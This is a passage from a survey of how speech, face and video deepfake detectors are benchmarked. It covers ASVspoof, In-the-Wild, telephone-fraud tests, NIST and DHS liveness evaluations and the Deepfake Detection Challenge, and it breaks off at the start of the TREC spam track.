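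In the 2021 deepfake test, teams could tune their systems against a held-out set for 42 days, and the leading system's EER fell steadily. On day 43, the organisers switched to the final test, which had new attacks, compression methods and data. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) reports that the EER then jumped above its day 0 level.

The genuine speech in the synthetic-speech tests of 2015, 2019 and 2021 also came mainly from one source, VCTK, a collection of recordings of about 100 people made in a single room built to suppress echoes. A detector could learn a lot about that room and its microphones, which would help it in all three contests.

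### Silence as a clue

If the fakes in a speech dataset start with less silence than the genuine recordings, a model can score well by measuring the silence. An attacker can defeat that model by adding or trimming a fraction of a second of silence.

Several ASVspoof datasets contained shortcuts like this. The 2017 replay data had artefacts from the recording process, and in 2019 and 2021 many fakes could be identified by the length of their silences. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, credit the discovery to work by Nicolas Müller's group in 2021 and to the organisers' own analysis of the 2021 contest, for which they had prepared a hidden part of the test with the silences trimmed.

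Lopez and colleagues ran five detectors on both parts. Each detector used a different pretrained model and was trained on the 2019 data with the silences left in.

| Pretrained model | Main 2021 transmission test | Hidden part, silences trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, 300 million parameters | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| XLS-R, 1 billion parameters | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| WavLM Large | 5.3% | 15.5% |
| XLSR-53 | 7.4% | 15.1% |
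| Whisper Medium | 9.5% | 20.3% |

The EERs doubled or tripled on the hidden part. A result from Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft suggests that this was not simply because the hidden part is harder. Their system discards silence before analysing the audio, and its EER was 6.4% on the main test and 6.5% on the hidden part. Discarding silence hurts its performance on the standard benchmark, however. Its EER on the 2019 test was 5.1%, while other leading systems report 1% or less. It would look much worse than those systems on a leaderboard, although part of their advantage probably comes from clues that an attacker can easily remove.

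### In-the-Wild

In 2022, researchers still tested nearly all spoof detectors on ASVspoof data alone. For *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve published designs, trained them on the 2019 data and tested them on speech from outside the series. They collected 17.2 hours of fakes of 58 politicians and celebrities from public files that their makers advertised as deepfakes, and 20.7 hours of genuine speech by the same people, matching background noise, emotion and length where they could. Later threshold tests also used this dataset, called In-the-Wild.

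| Detector | EER on ASVspoof 2019 | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.2% | 37.2% |
| RawPC | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| RawNet2 | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| LCNN | 6.4% | 65.6% |
| MesoInception | 10.0% | 37.4% |

Guessing gives an EER of 50%. Müller and colleagues describe the increase as 200 to 1,000 percent, or up to about tenfold, but the error of their best contest system rose thirtyfold. The ranking held only loosely. RawGAT-ST stayed near the top, but MesoInception, which had made three times as many errors as RawPC on the contest data, did better than RawPC on In-the-Wild. (Results for both varied by around ten points between training runs, so their order is uncertain.)

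More training data of the same kind helped little. The group added the 2019 test recordings to the training data of the system that had done best on In-the-Wild, a version of RawNet2 that takes four-second audio clips as input, and its EER there fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%.

In-the-Wild is no longer especially hard. Lopez and colleagues trained newer detectors on the same 2019 data and reached an error rate of 4.8% with a pretrained model of 1 billion parameters. A smaller model reached 4.3% when they randomly distorted the training audio. Adding their own collection of artificially processed speech lowered the error rate to 2.1%. The 2022 result is still important because it shows how badly a generation of detectors failed outside the benchmark, but it does not describe current systems.

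### How the organisers rebuilt the contest

ASVspoof 5 addresses many of these criticisms. It took 18 teams two and a half years to prepare. Wang and colleagues replaced the studio recordings with home recordings by about 2,000 volunteers from LibriVox, a free audiobook project, who used their own equipment. Experts in speech synthesis contributed the attacks, using eight algorithms for the training data, eight others for the development data and 16 more for the test, so no team could train on the attacks it would face. They also tuned some attacks against stand-in detectors, and seven of the 16 test attacks are adversarial.

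The organisers compressed part of the test audio using codecs that included Encodec, which compresses and reconstructs speech with a neural network. To reduce shortcuts that detectors could use, they made the genuine and fake recordings more similar in peak volume, total length, and silence at the start and end.

In the closed condition, teams trained spoof detectors only on the contest's data. In the open condition, they could use pretrained speech models, as long as those models had not been trained on the speakers or source recordings used in the test. The organisers separated the two conditions because a model trained on the test's source material has an unfair advantage, and overlap between pretraining and test data is becoming hard to avoid.

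They also changed the metric for the stand-alone task from the EER to the decision cost, in which a false alarm counts 1.9 times as much as a missed attack. The minimum cost decides the ranking, but Wang and colleagues also computed the actual cost at a preset threshold of $-\ln 1.9$, or about −0.64.

A second task tested whole systems that verify the speaker and reject fakes. Its cost has three parts:

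$$C=1.58\,P_{\text{rejected}}+0.16\,P_{\text{impostor}}+0.84\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

The metric weights the rates at which the system rejects the right person, accepts an ordinary impostor and accepts a fake. Accepting a fake counts about five times as much as accepting an ordinary impostor, which almost reverses the priorities of the NIST evaluations.

### What the 53 teams achieved

In the closed condition for stand-alone detectors, 27 teams beat the organisers' best baseline. They had the most trouble with a legacy system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the least with two recent voice-cloning systems. Detectors that handle the latest technology can evidently still miss an old method. Adversarial changes designed to fool spoof detectors also raised detection costs substantially. With Encodec compression, the best team had a detection cost of 0.35 and the runner-up 0.55.

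Pretrained models helped a great deal in the open condition, where detection costs fell for every type of attack and the legacy system became one of the easiest to detect. The hardest attack to detect was now a publicly available cloning system, with a cost of 0.33. In the task that combined spoof detection with speaker verification, the best cost fell from 0.28 in the closed condition to 0.07 in the open one. The winning open entry used twelve spoof detectors and one speaker verification system, and the next four entries had costs between 0.11 and 0.14.

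The calibration results were much weaker. The entry with the lowest minimum cost in the open stand-alone task, from a team labelled T45, had an actual cost close to 1.0. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but the preset threshold was −0.64, so the system accepted every recording, including the fakes.

The fault was easy to repair. Converting each score $y$ from a probability to log-odds, $\ln\bigl(y/(1-y)\bigr)$, removed most of the excess cost. The third-placed team, T27, had calibrated its scores before submitting them and did well on both measures. T45's failure probably had more to do with the incentives than with its engineers, since the ranking gave them no reason to calibrate.

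The organisers then asked the top five teams in the open condition to run their systems on other datasets. Four agreed, and these are their equal error rates (EERs):

| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, transmission | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
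| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Systems that led the field in 2024 made errors on more than 10% of the recordings from 2015, although the attacks were nine years old. The Intel detector, trained on 2019 data, had an EER of only 0.43% on the same recordings, so the 2015 fakes are not inherently hard to detect. The 2015 and 2019 datasets both come from the VCTK speakers, and much of the low error within the older series probably came from training and testing on speech from the same source.

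The ranking also changed across datasets. T43 was the weakest of the four on ASVspoof 5 and by far the worst on the 2019 data, but the best on In-the-Wild.

Lopez and colleagues traced a similar failure in the opposite direction, in which a detector mistook genuine speech for fake. The detector, trained on 2019 data and their own collection, had an EER of 19.3% on ASVspoof 5. It recognised the fakes almost perfectly, but its training data contained no compressed recordings, and it took the effects of compression in the test set for signs of forgery. Training on ASVspoof 5's own data reduced the EER to 7.7%, and adding noise, echo and distortion reduced it further to 3.6%. The best single system in the contest had an EER of 5.6%.

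### The organisers' road map

Wang and colleagues conclude that current detectors overfit to particular datasets and call generalisation the "holy grail" of the field. They tried to make their own detector generalise by training it on different mixtures of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data. Its average EER over 14 test sets ranged from 11% to 20% depending on the mixture, and no mixture gave acceptable results on all 14.

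For future editions, the organisers want genuine speech in more languages and recording conditions. All the contests so far have been in English, and audiobook reading sounds little like a conversation with a bank. The organisers would keep the training data fairly uniform, so that models learn the signs of forgery instead of differences between microphones, and would vary the test data. They also say the main ranking may in future depend on calibration, as it already does in NIST's evaluations.

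The organisers expect the definition of fake speech to change. ASVspoof 5 labels speech as fake if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it. But a neural codec rebuilds a genuine caller's speech with much the same technology as a synthesiser and can leave the same traces, so a detector trained to find those traces may reject genuine callers whose phone or software uses such a codec. The organisers also propose tests in which systems identify the tool that made a fake, which could help investigators link several frauds to one source.

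One concern is that the core designs of top ASVspoof entries have become much alike, although the entries differ in how they distort training data and combine systems. Progress now seems to depend heavily on the data.

Some of the organisers work for companies with an interest in the results. Héctor Delgado is at Microsoft, and Hemlata Tak is at Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for call centres. These links make it easier to put the methods into products, and they bring in people who know what real calls sound like. But they also let vendors' employees help decide which attacks and error costs become standard in the field. The published results show no sign of bias towards their employers, and Delgado has led one of the harshest critiques of the field's datasets.

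### Detectors on the telephone

In that critique, a Microsoft study, Delgado and colleagues mainly object that most datasets contain the clean audio a synthesiser produces, whereas a bank hears the audio after a fraudster has fed it into a phone call. The fraudster may inject it directly or play it through a loudspeaker, and the telephone network then distorts it further.

Eighty participants in several countries called staged call-centre agents, playing both honest customers and fraudsters. They worked from scripts, improvised the rest, and made fake voices with tools of their own choice, ten in all. The calls yielded 2,263 segments, of which 1,120 contained fakes. None of the segments were used for training.

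The main measure was the share of fakes detected when the system flags 1% of genuine speech as fake. The best system overall detected 88.2% of injected fakes and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. If attacks were as rare as in the million-call example, nearly all of its alarms would still be false. The lower detection rate for loudspeaker playback is a problem for the ASVspoof series, because ASVspoof 5 includes no replay attacks.

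The study also compared using a larger model with training on better data as ways to improve a detector. Adding about 70,000 clips that had passed through real phone calls improved results on the staged calls more than adding about 478,000 clips of artificially processed speech. A small network with 3.6 million parameters, trained on all the extra data, outperformed networks with about 317 million parameters trained only on the public datasets. When large networks had the same extra data, the small one still had the best result on injected fakes, 89.4%, but a large one did much better on fakes played through loudspeakers.

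The extra data cut the share of attacks that the best overall system missed on a pool of public tests from 25.2% to 15.3%, a relative reduction of 39%. The team reports a 57% improvement on the staged calls.

This is probably the closest public test to telephone banking, but the fraudsters were played by volunteers with no money at stake. With 1,143 genuine segments, a false-alarm rate of 1% is about 11 errors, so a few unusual callers could move the threshold noticeably. The threshold also seems to have been set using the test calls, which a bank could not do with the calls it has to screen.

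### Social media and real fraud

Detectors do worse on speech from social media. Li and colleagues collected 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. All eleven detectors they tested had an EER between 40% and 50%. The detector with an EER of 0.15% on the 2019 contest data had 7.3% on In-the-Wild and 49.4% on the new collection, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

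They also trained that design separately on eight datasets. These are four of the results:

| Training data | EER on ASVspoof 2019 | EER on the multilingual set |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 49.4% |
| Codecfake | 2.0% | 35.9% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.9% | 42.9% |
| SpoofCeleb (speech of celebrities from online video) | 20.8% | 27.7% |

Of the eight versions, the one trained on ASVspoof 2019 performed best on the contest test and worst on the multilingual set, so choosing training data by contest score would have meant picking the worst of the eight for social media.

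The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. When no label identified a clip as AI-generated, the researchers judged it partly by whether its content fitted the speaker, although they left out doubtful cases. The balance of real and fake clips also differs greatly between platforms. Results for single languages are erratic, with one detector at 1.4% for Hebrew and 80.4% for French, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some language samples are small. But the drop is too large and too consistent for these problems to explain all of it.

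Schäfer and Steinebach, in *Reality Check*, tested five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5. The best had an EER of 10.6% on In-the-Wild and about 38% on SocialDF, a newer collection drawn mainly from Instagram. Some of the SocialDF error may come from the labels, because the collection includes faked videos, which can carry genuine sound. Lopez and colleagues had the same problem with another video collection and treated all its audio as authentic.

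Evidence from actual crime is scarcer. Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, gathered material from online scam campaigns, mostly fraudulent advertisements. Their main test collection has 352 verified fraudulent videos and 590 genuine clips, covering 327 people. Detectors trained on standard benchmarks did poorly on it. Adding noise and compression to the training data helped modestly, but adding examples from real scams helped significantly, even though none of the people in those examples appeared in the test. These fakes are aimed at the public, so the result is more relevant to screening advertisements than to protecting a bank's phone line.

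### Moving a threshold to new data

Most of these studies report EERs, which rely on a threshold chosen after the correct labels are known. When Zhou and Wang applied a threshold from the 2019 contest data to In-the-Wild, their detector rejected most of the genuine speech. On part of the 2021 deepfake data, its EER was 7.9%, but at the 2019 threshold it rejected 33.9% of genuine recordings and accepted 0.2% of fakes.

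None of the seven repairs tested without labelled data was reliably safe on both datasets. One came from speaker verification, where engineers often adjust a score by comparing it with scores from a group of similar recordings. It raised the equal error rate (EER) on In-the-Wild from 11.2% to 60.2%. The comparison group in speaker verification contains only impostors, whereas unlabelled audio mixes genuine and fake speech. Each fake tends to be compared with other fakes, so the adjustment removes the difference between genuine and fake scores that the detector relies on.

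A poorly chosen threshold can also let fake speech through. Schäfer and Steinebach used a seemingly natural default, the point where a detector assigns equal probability to a recording being genuine or fake. All three detectors tested at that threshold accepted every one of the full SocialDF recordings. A bank might not notice this failure until it had lost money, whereas customer complaints would alert it within hours to the failure that Zhou and Wang found.

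Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers report the equal error rate together with the false acceptance and false rejection rates at a threshold carried over from the training data. ASVspoof 5 took a step in this direction with its actual detection cost, which shows whether a team has calibrated its scores for the contest. A system with well-calibrated scores in the contest could still fail on a new phone network.

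### Can anyone collect enough data?

Berisha and colleagues argue that these failures are permanent. A detector has to work across devices, rooms, codecs, speaking styles, languages and synthesis tools, and these conditions occur in combination. If a developer needs $n$ examples of each combination, the total is

$$N=n\times|\text{devices}|\times|\text{rooms}|\times|\text{codecs}|\times|\text{languages}|\times|\text{tools}|\times\cdots$$

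Ten options for each of the five conditions shown give 100,000 combinations, and one new synthesis tool adds another 10,000. Because combinations multiply while researchers collect data piece by piece, the gap between possible combinations and those covered by data keeps growing. Berisha and colleagues call this gap "coverage debt". Attackers can look for uncovered combinations, so security depends on the worst case rather than the benchmark average.

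They add that more data would not help beyond a certain point. As synthesis improves and phone lines degrade genuine speech, synthetic and genuine recordings come to overlap, and no detector can tell the overlapping ones apart.

For evidence, Berisha and colleagues reanalysed results from *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. That study pairs more than 150 synthesisers with nine kinds of genuine speech and calculates an EER for each pair, because a pooled EER gives most weight to whichever synthesiser supplied the most recordings. They grouped the results of the study's strongest detector by year and setting. Errors were low for fakes released from 2019 to 2022 and rose sharply for those from 2024. The detector also had more difficulty with meetings, interviews and social media than with read speech.

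The multiplication is the weak step in the argument because it assumes that a detector learns nothing about one combination from another. If a detector learns to ignore telephone noise with one synthesiser, it may also ignore it with the next, and the data requirement is then closer to a sum than to a product. Berisha and colleagues reply that detectors rely on small leftover differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary too much between conditions for such learning to transfer.

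Results on In-the-Wild count against the strong form of that reply. The best detector of 2022 had an EER of 33.9%, but pretrained models later got below 5% with essentially the same fakes to learn from. These models had first trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech, and what they learned carried over to speakers, microphones and synthesis tools that the 2019 training data never covered.

Other results support Berisha and colleagues. The detector in their analysis did badly on the 2024 fakes even though it is built on a large pretrained model. On the multilingual set, the pretrained design that leads on ASVspoof 2019 did slightly worse than AASIST, an older and much smaller detector. More training data does not always help either. When Lopez and colleagues added ASVspoof 5 to their training data, errors fell on some test sets and rose on others, including In-the-Wild. In the comparison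 by year, however, fakes from different years also come from different collections, which may explain some of the rise in 2024.

Pretraining seems to have postponed the problem more than solved it. How much of the problem remains also depends on where the detector is used. A detector meant for any clip on the internet must handle nearly every combination of conditions. A bank's detector mostly handles one or two languages over a few phone networks, and the Microsoft study suggests that a moderate amount of data from those networks would help considerably. The bank would still have to keep collecting fakes and retraining as new synthesis tools appear.

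Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), whose first author is also affiliated with the detection company Reality Defender, have built a toolkit that runs a detector on 28 public datasets and shows where it is weak. This can give a buyer more information than a single leaderboard figure, but it cannot test the detector against tools that nobody has released yet. Berisha and colleagues would therefore use detectors to flag suspicious calls for further checks, and would not decide whether to move money or open an account on a detector's score alone.

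## Detecting face spoofs and deepfake video

Faked faces cause trouble in two different settings. When a bank asks a new customer to look into a phone camera, an attacker can hold up a photograph, a screen or a mask. The bank chooses the software that takes the picture and can ask the customer to try again. A platform or a voter judging whether a posted video of a politician is genuine has no such control, and has to work with a copy that other people have already cropped and compressed.

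### Contests on fake fingers and faces

The LivDet contests began in 2009 with fingerprints. Every two years the organisers make artificial fingerprints, mix them with real ones and ask teams to separate them. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) reports a noticeable fall in error rates up to 2021, but progress depended on which fakes the organisers used. The best entry in 2017 classified about 95% of prints correctly (*LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017*, 2018). In 2021 the organisers introduced a new way of making fakes. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) reports that this particularly affected the results of the 23 entries.

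Early editions of LivDet scored only the spoof detector. From 2019, teams had to submit a system that also checks whether the fingerprint matches the enrolled person, because a real lock combines both checks into one decision (*LivDet in Action*, 2019).

The LivDet-Face competition fixed the threshold in advance. According to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021), each system in the 2021 round scored an image from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counted as genuine. If a system found no face, its result counted as correct for an attack and as an error for a genuine image. Teams therefore had to calibrate their own scores, which the main ASVspoof ranking never required.

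A participant in the 2024 ChaLearn face anti-spoofing challenge alleged a leak between training and test data in the contest's forum and asked the organisers to inspect the winners' code and logs (siom.keling, 2024, *Training data verification*).

### Government tests of identity checks

NIST ran a larger test on images it never released. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. The algorithms were given ordinary photos and videos, taken without infrared or 3D cameras and without instructions to the user. NIST used only attack types that were already public, so developers could have prepared for them.

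Several developers' algorithms detected printed photos, screen replays and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm had high error rates on some other types of attack. Even with realistic silicone masks, only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*.

In its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, the US Department of Homeland Security tested products for detecting face spoofs with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 staged attacks (Biometric Update, *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*). Six products were active, meaning that the user has to do something for the camera, and 15 were passive. The department wanted false alarms below 3% and ideally at 1%. It also wanted active checks to take under 30 seconds and satisfy more than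 90% of users (targets from Biometric Update, *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*).

A passive product from Paravision had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and missed 3.3% of attacks. Its combined error was 3.6%, and the next best was 8.5%, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T's liveness detection demo*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that in a follow-up, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, only two of six active products met the limit for false alarms and three met the limit for missed attacks.

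Results from the vendor ID R&D allow a rough comparison between laboratory and product. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that the vendor's software missed almost no printed photos or replays in the NIST test. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that it caught every spoof in the Homeland Security demonstration and met the 3% false-alarm limit on both Android devices. The vendor's accuracy seems to have carried over, at least against familiar physical attacks. But Homeland Security anonymises its results and companies with good scores then identify themselves, so the public knows little about which companies failed.

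All of these attackers were also staff or volunteers following a script. The department began extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents only in September 2026, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026).

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge, step by step

Facebook, now Meta, launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. The company spent about $10 million, according to Engadget, and offered $1 million in prizes. The contest is a useful example because the organisers built two test sets and published results for both.

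For *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) filmed 3,426 paid actors in ordinary surroundings and swapped faces with several methods. Teams trained on about 119,000 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fake.

While the contest ran, a public leaderboard ranked entries on 4,000 other clips, half of them fake. The clips featured new actors and one face-swapping method missing from the training data. By the deadline in March 2020, 2,114 teams had submitted 35,109 models.

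The organisers then ran the final entries on 10,000 clips that no team had seen. Half of these clips were again fake, but only half of the set came from the paid actors. The rest was genuine and fake video from the internet. The organisers also added distortions that were absent from the leaderboard set, such as a dog-face filter. The final entry from Facebook's own researchers, who were not eligible for prizes, dropped out because of run-time problems when the organisers ran the code.

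Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public set scored 82.56%. The winner on the hidden set, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% there and had ranked fourth on the public set. The post calls both figures accuracy, but Meta's dataset page (2020) calls the higher one average precision, which combines results over many thresholds. Guessing would score about 50% on either measure.

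The official ranking used log loss, which rewards a system for giving sensible probabilities:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip, and $p_i$ is the system's probability that clip $i$ is fake. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.693, and about 40% of the final submissions did worse. A system that is 99% sure a genuine clip is fake scores 4.6 on that clip.

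| Team | Public rank | Whole hidden set | Paid-actor clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| \WM/ | 37 | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The table suggests that most of the fall from 82% to 65% came from an unfamiliar kind of video rather than from teams tuning to the leaderboard, although tuning may have contributed to the reshuffled ranks. All five winners did well on the hidden set's paid-actor clips, which no team had seen before. On the internet clips, NTechLab did slightly worse than guessing and the other four did little better.

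NTechLab was the best of the five on paid-actor clips, with a log loss of 0.17, and the worst on internet clips. If the organisers had used only paid-actor clips in the hidden test set, deepfake detection would have looked close to solved. Keeping a test set secret prevents entrants from tuning to it, but the results can still mislead if the set resembles the training data more than the videos detectors face in deployment.

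A 2026 contest supports the same conclusion. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the organisers released a public test set 24 hours before the end and allowed one submission on it. They then ran the top entries on a private set and found no major change in ranking, probably because entrants had so little opportunity to tune their systems to the public set.

Dolhansky and colleagues interpreted their results more favourably. Across all submissions, models that did well on paid-actor clips tended to do well on internet clips, although the order at the top changed. The best models also reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.734 on internet clips. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, and guessing gives 0.5. So the models retained some ability to tell fakes from genuine clips but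 were far too confident in their answers.

That ability would be of limited use on a platform. At a strict threshold that caught 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the winner's alarms were correct. Dolhansky and colleagues adjust such figures for the base rate with a weighted precision:

$$wP=\frac{TP}{TP+\alpha\,FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of fakes caught, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $\alpha$ is the ratio of genuine videos to fakes in deployment divided by the same ratio in the test. With $\alpha=100$, the winner's precision falls from 98% to about 33%. The organizers guessed that fakes might be fewer than one in a million videos.

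### The disqualified leaders

Seferbekov won only after Facebook removed the top two teams in the preliminary standings. The leading team, All Faces Are Real, had added face images from YouTube videos and a public photo collection, under licences that it believed allowed the use. The rules permitted outside data if it was free to all entrants and teams announced it on the contest forum. Facebook also asked the team for permission from the people pictured, which the team could not get because it didn't know who they were (Synced, *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner*, 2020).

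The team said that nobody had explained this stricter requirement before the deadline. Seferbekov had asked how the organisers would check outside data, and a separate question he asked about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. All Faces Are Real appears seventh in the final list. Facebook's concern was reasonable, since it had paid actors precisely to avoid using faces without consent, but it enforced the rule too late. As a result, the official winner was not the entry with the best score on the hidden set.

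### Detectors on videos that people shared

By 2024, fakes no longer consisted mainly of face swaps. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as possibly manipulated. They also collected audio, on which open speech detectors fell to near guessing. These are the AUCs for video and images:

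| Detector | Original benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining on part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT, video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN, video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow, video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| UFD, images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE, images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR, images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial, video | | 0.79 | |
| Best commercial, images | | 0.90 | |

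Chandra and colleagues report an average AUC loss of 50% for video and 45% for images, though the three video detectors in the table average about 41%. These percentages understate the damage because an AUC of 0.5 is chance level, so a detector that falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5 has lost almost all its ability to tell real from fake.

The best commercial products did much better, with 78% accuracy on video and 82% on images. But GenConViT reached 75% on video after retraining, which suggests that the vendors' advantage comes largely from their data. The collection is harder to classify than an ordinary feed, because people tend to submit what they can't judge. The team used disagreements between its labellers to estimate that trained analysts would get at least 90% right.

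*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of mainly American political fakes introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). The best academic detectors had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Three detectors built for older kinds of fakes, under a DARPA programme that had ended, each missed more than 80% of the fake images.

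The nine commercial image tools ranged in accuracy from 49% to 94%. The best, Reality Defender, missed 5.5% of fakes. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than a program that labels everything fake. That baseline is strong only because most items are fake. The published accuracies imply about 200 fake images and 141 fake videos, with only 32 genuine items of each kind.

The video tools failed in different ways. By the same arithmetic, AI or Not missed 17% of the fakes and flagged about 19 of the 32 genuine videos as fake, while Hive Moderation missed 66% of the fakes and flagged about three genuine videos. Hive had the better AUC, 0.78 against 0.59, so a different threshold would have improved its results considerably, but Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users have no labelled examples to help them choose one.

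General-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well. GPT-5 had the highest AUC of any system on video, 0.85, but it missed 37% of the fake videos. Some of these chatbots can search the web, so they may have found news reports debunking a famous fake instead of detecting anything in the picture.

Open detectors seem to lose more accuracy than the best commercial ones. Open models fall from near-perfect scores to near guessing, while the best products keep a useful part of their accuracy. Nobody can calculate the vendors' loss in the same way without their scores on the older benchmarks. Advertised accuracy is a poor substitute for those scores, since several companies claimed more than 98%, but four of the tools that Lin and colleagues tested scored below 65% on images.

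The gap had not closed by July 2026. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a collection of deceptive images on which the performance of leading detectors falls towards chance, and a test in which simple changes to image quality defeat most open detectors.

### What platforms and governments use

Engadget reported that Facebook already had its own deepfake detector in 2020 and did not plan to install the winning models soon. Facebook intended to use the findings to improve that detector, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*. Parts of the winning methods may therefore have been used in Facebook's detector, but outsiders cannot tell how much the contest helped without that detector's error rates.

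The British government has tried to build a market for detectors. Its first Deepfake Detection Challenge opened in May 2024 with more than 150 participants from government, policing, industry and universities (Accelerated Capability Environment, *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, 2024). A second round combined benchmark tests with a live event in January 2026 (CREST, *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*). Microsoft hosted the event, where more than 350 people spent four days sorting real, fake and partly altered media in invented cases of fraud, election interference and organised crime.

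In February 2026 the UK government announced a permanent framework for evaluating deepfake detectors against threats such as impersonation, fraud and sexual abuse. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, welcomed it. *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* says the framework will show where detection falls short and set expectations for industry. Neither that document nor *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, which the government published two weeks later, gives error rates, and the public record so far consists of attendance figures and plans.

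*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reported in October that the Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, is developing an AI system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 1 December that the government had refused to outlaw such fakes, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real. The two positions are compatible because a warning only has to prompt a candidate to look at a video, and candidates usually know whether they said something. A criminal court would need much stronger evidence than any of these detectors has yet provided.

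## Spam tests that imitated a working filter

Anyone with a mailbox receives thousands of spam messages and can usually recognise them. Organisers of spam contests could therefore use real attacks, whereas organisers of voice and face contests mostly had to stage theirs. Spam contests could also imitate a filter in daily use, which sorts each message as it arrives and learns from its user's corrections.

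The TREC Spam Track ran from 2005 to 2007. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is NIST's yearly series of shared tasks on search. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo in Canada coordinated the spam track.

### One message at a time

Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes a test in which a program passed the messages in a recorded mailbox to a filter one at a time, in order of arrival. For each message, the filter returned a verdict, spam or legitimate, and a score for how likely the message was to be spam. The program then supplied the correct label, and the filter updated itself before receiving the next message. Each message served first as a test item and then as a training example, so the contest needed no separate training set. Filters had no network access, so they could not do live lookups in blacklists of known spam senders.

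Few people will publish their email, so the organisers built a public collection from two sources. The legitimate messages came from the energy company Enron, whose staff email a US regulator had released during an investigation. Cormack and Lynam added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005, rewriting names, addresses and dates so that the spam seemed to have reached Enron in 2001 and 2002. A filter could have learned to detect these alterations instead of spam, so the organisers ran two filters on the mixture, inspected the features the filters had learned, and removed a handful of giveaways, such as wrong daylight saving times.

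Three people also provided their own mailboxes, under the names Mr. X, S. B. and T. M., as hidden test sets. Teams submitted their programs, and the mailbox owners ran them.

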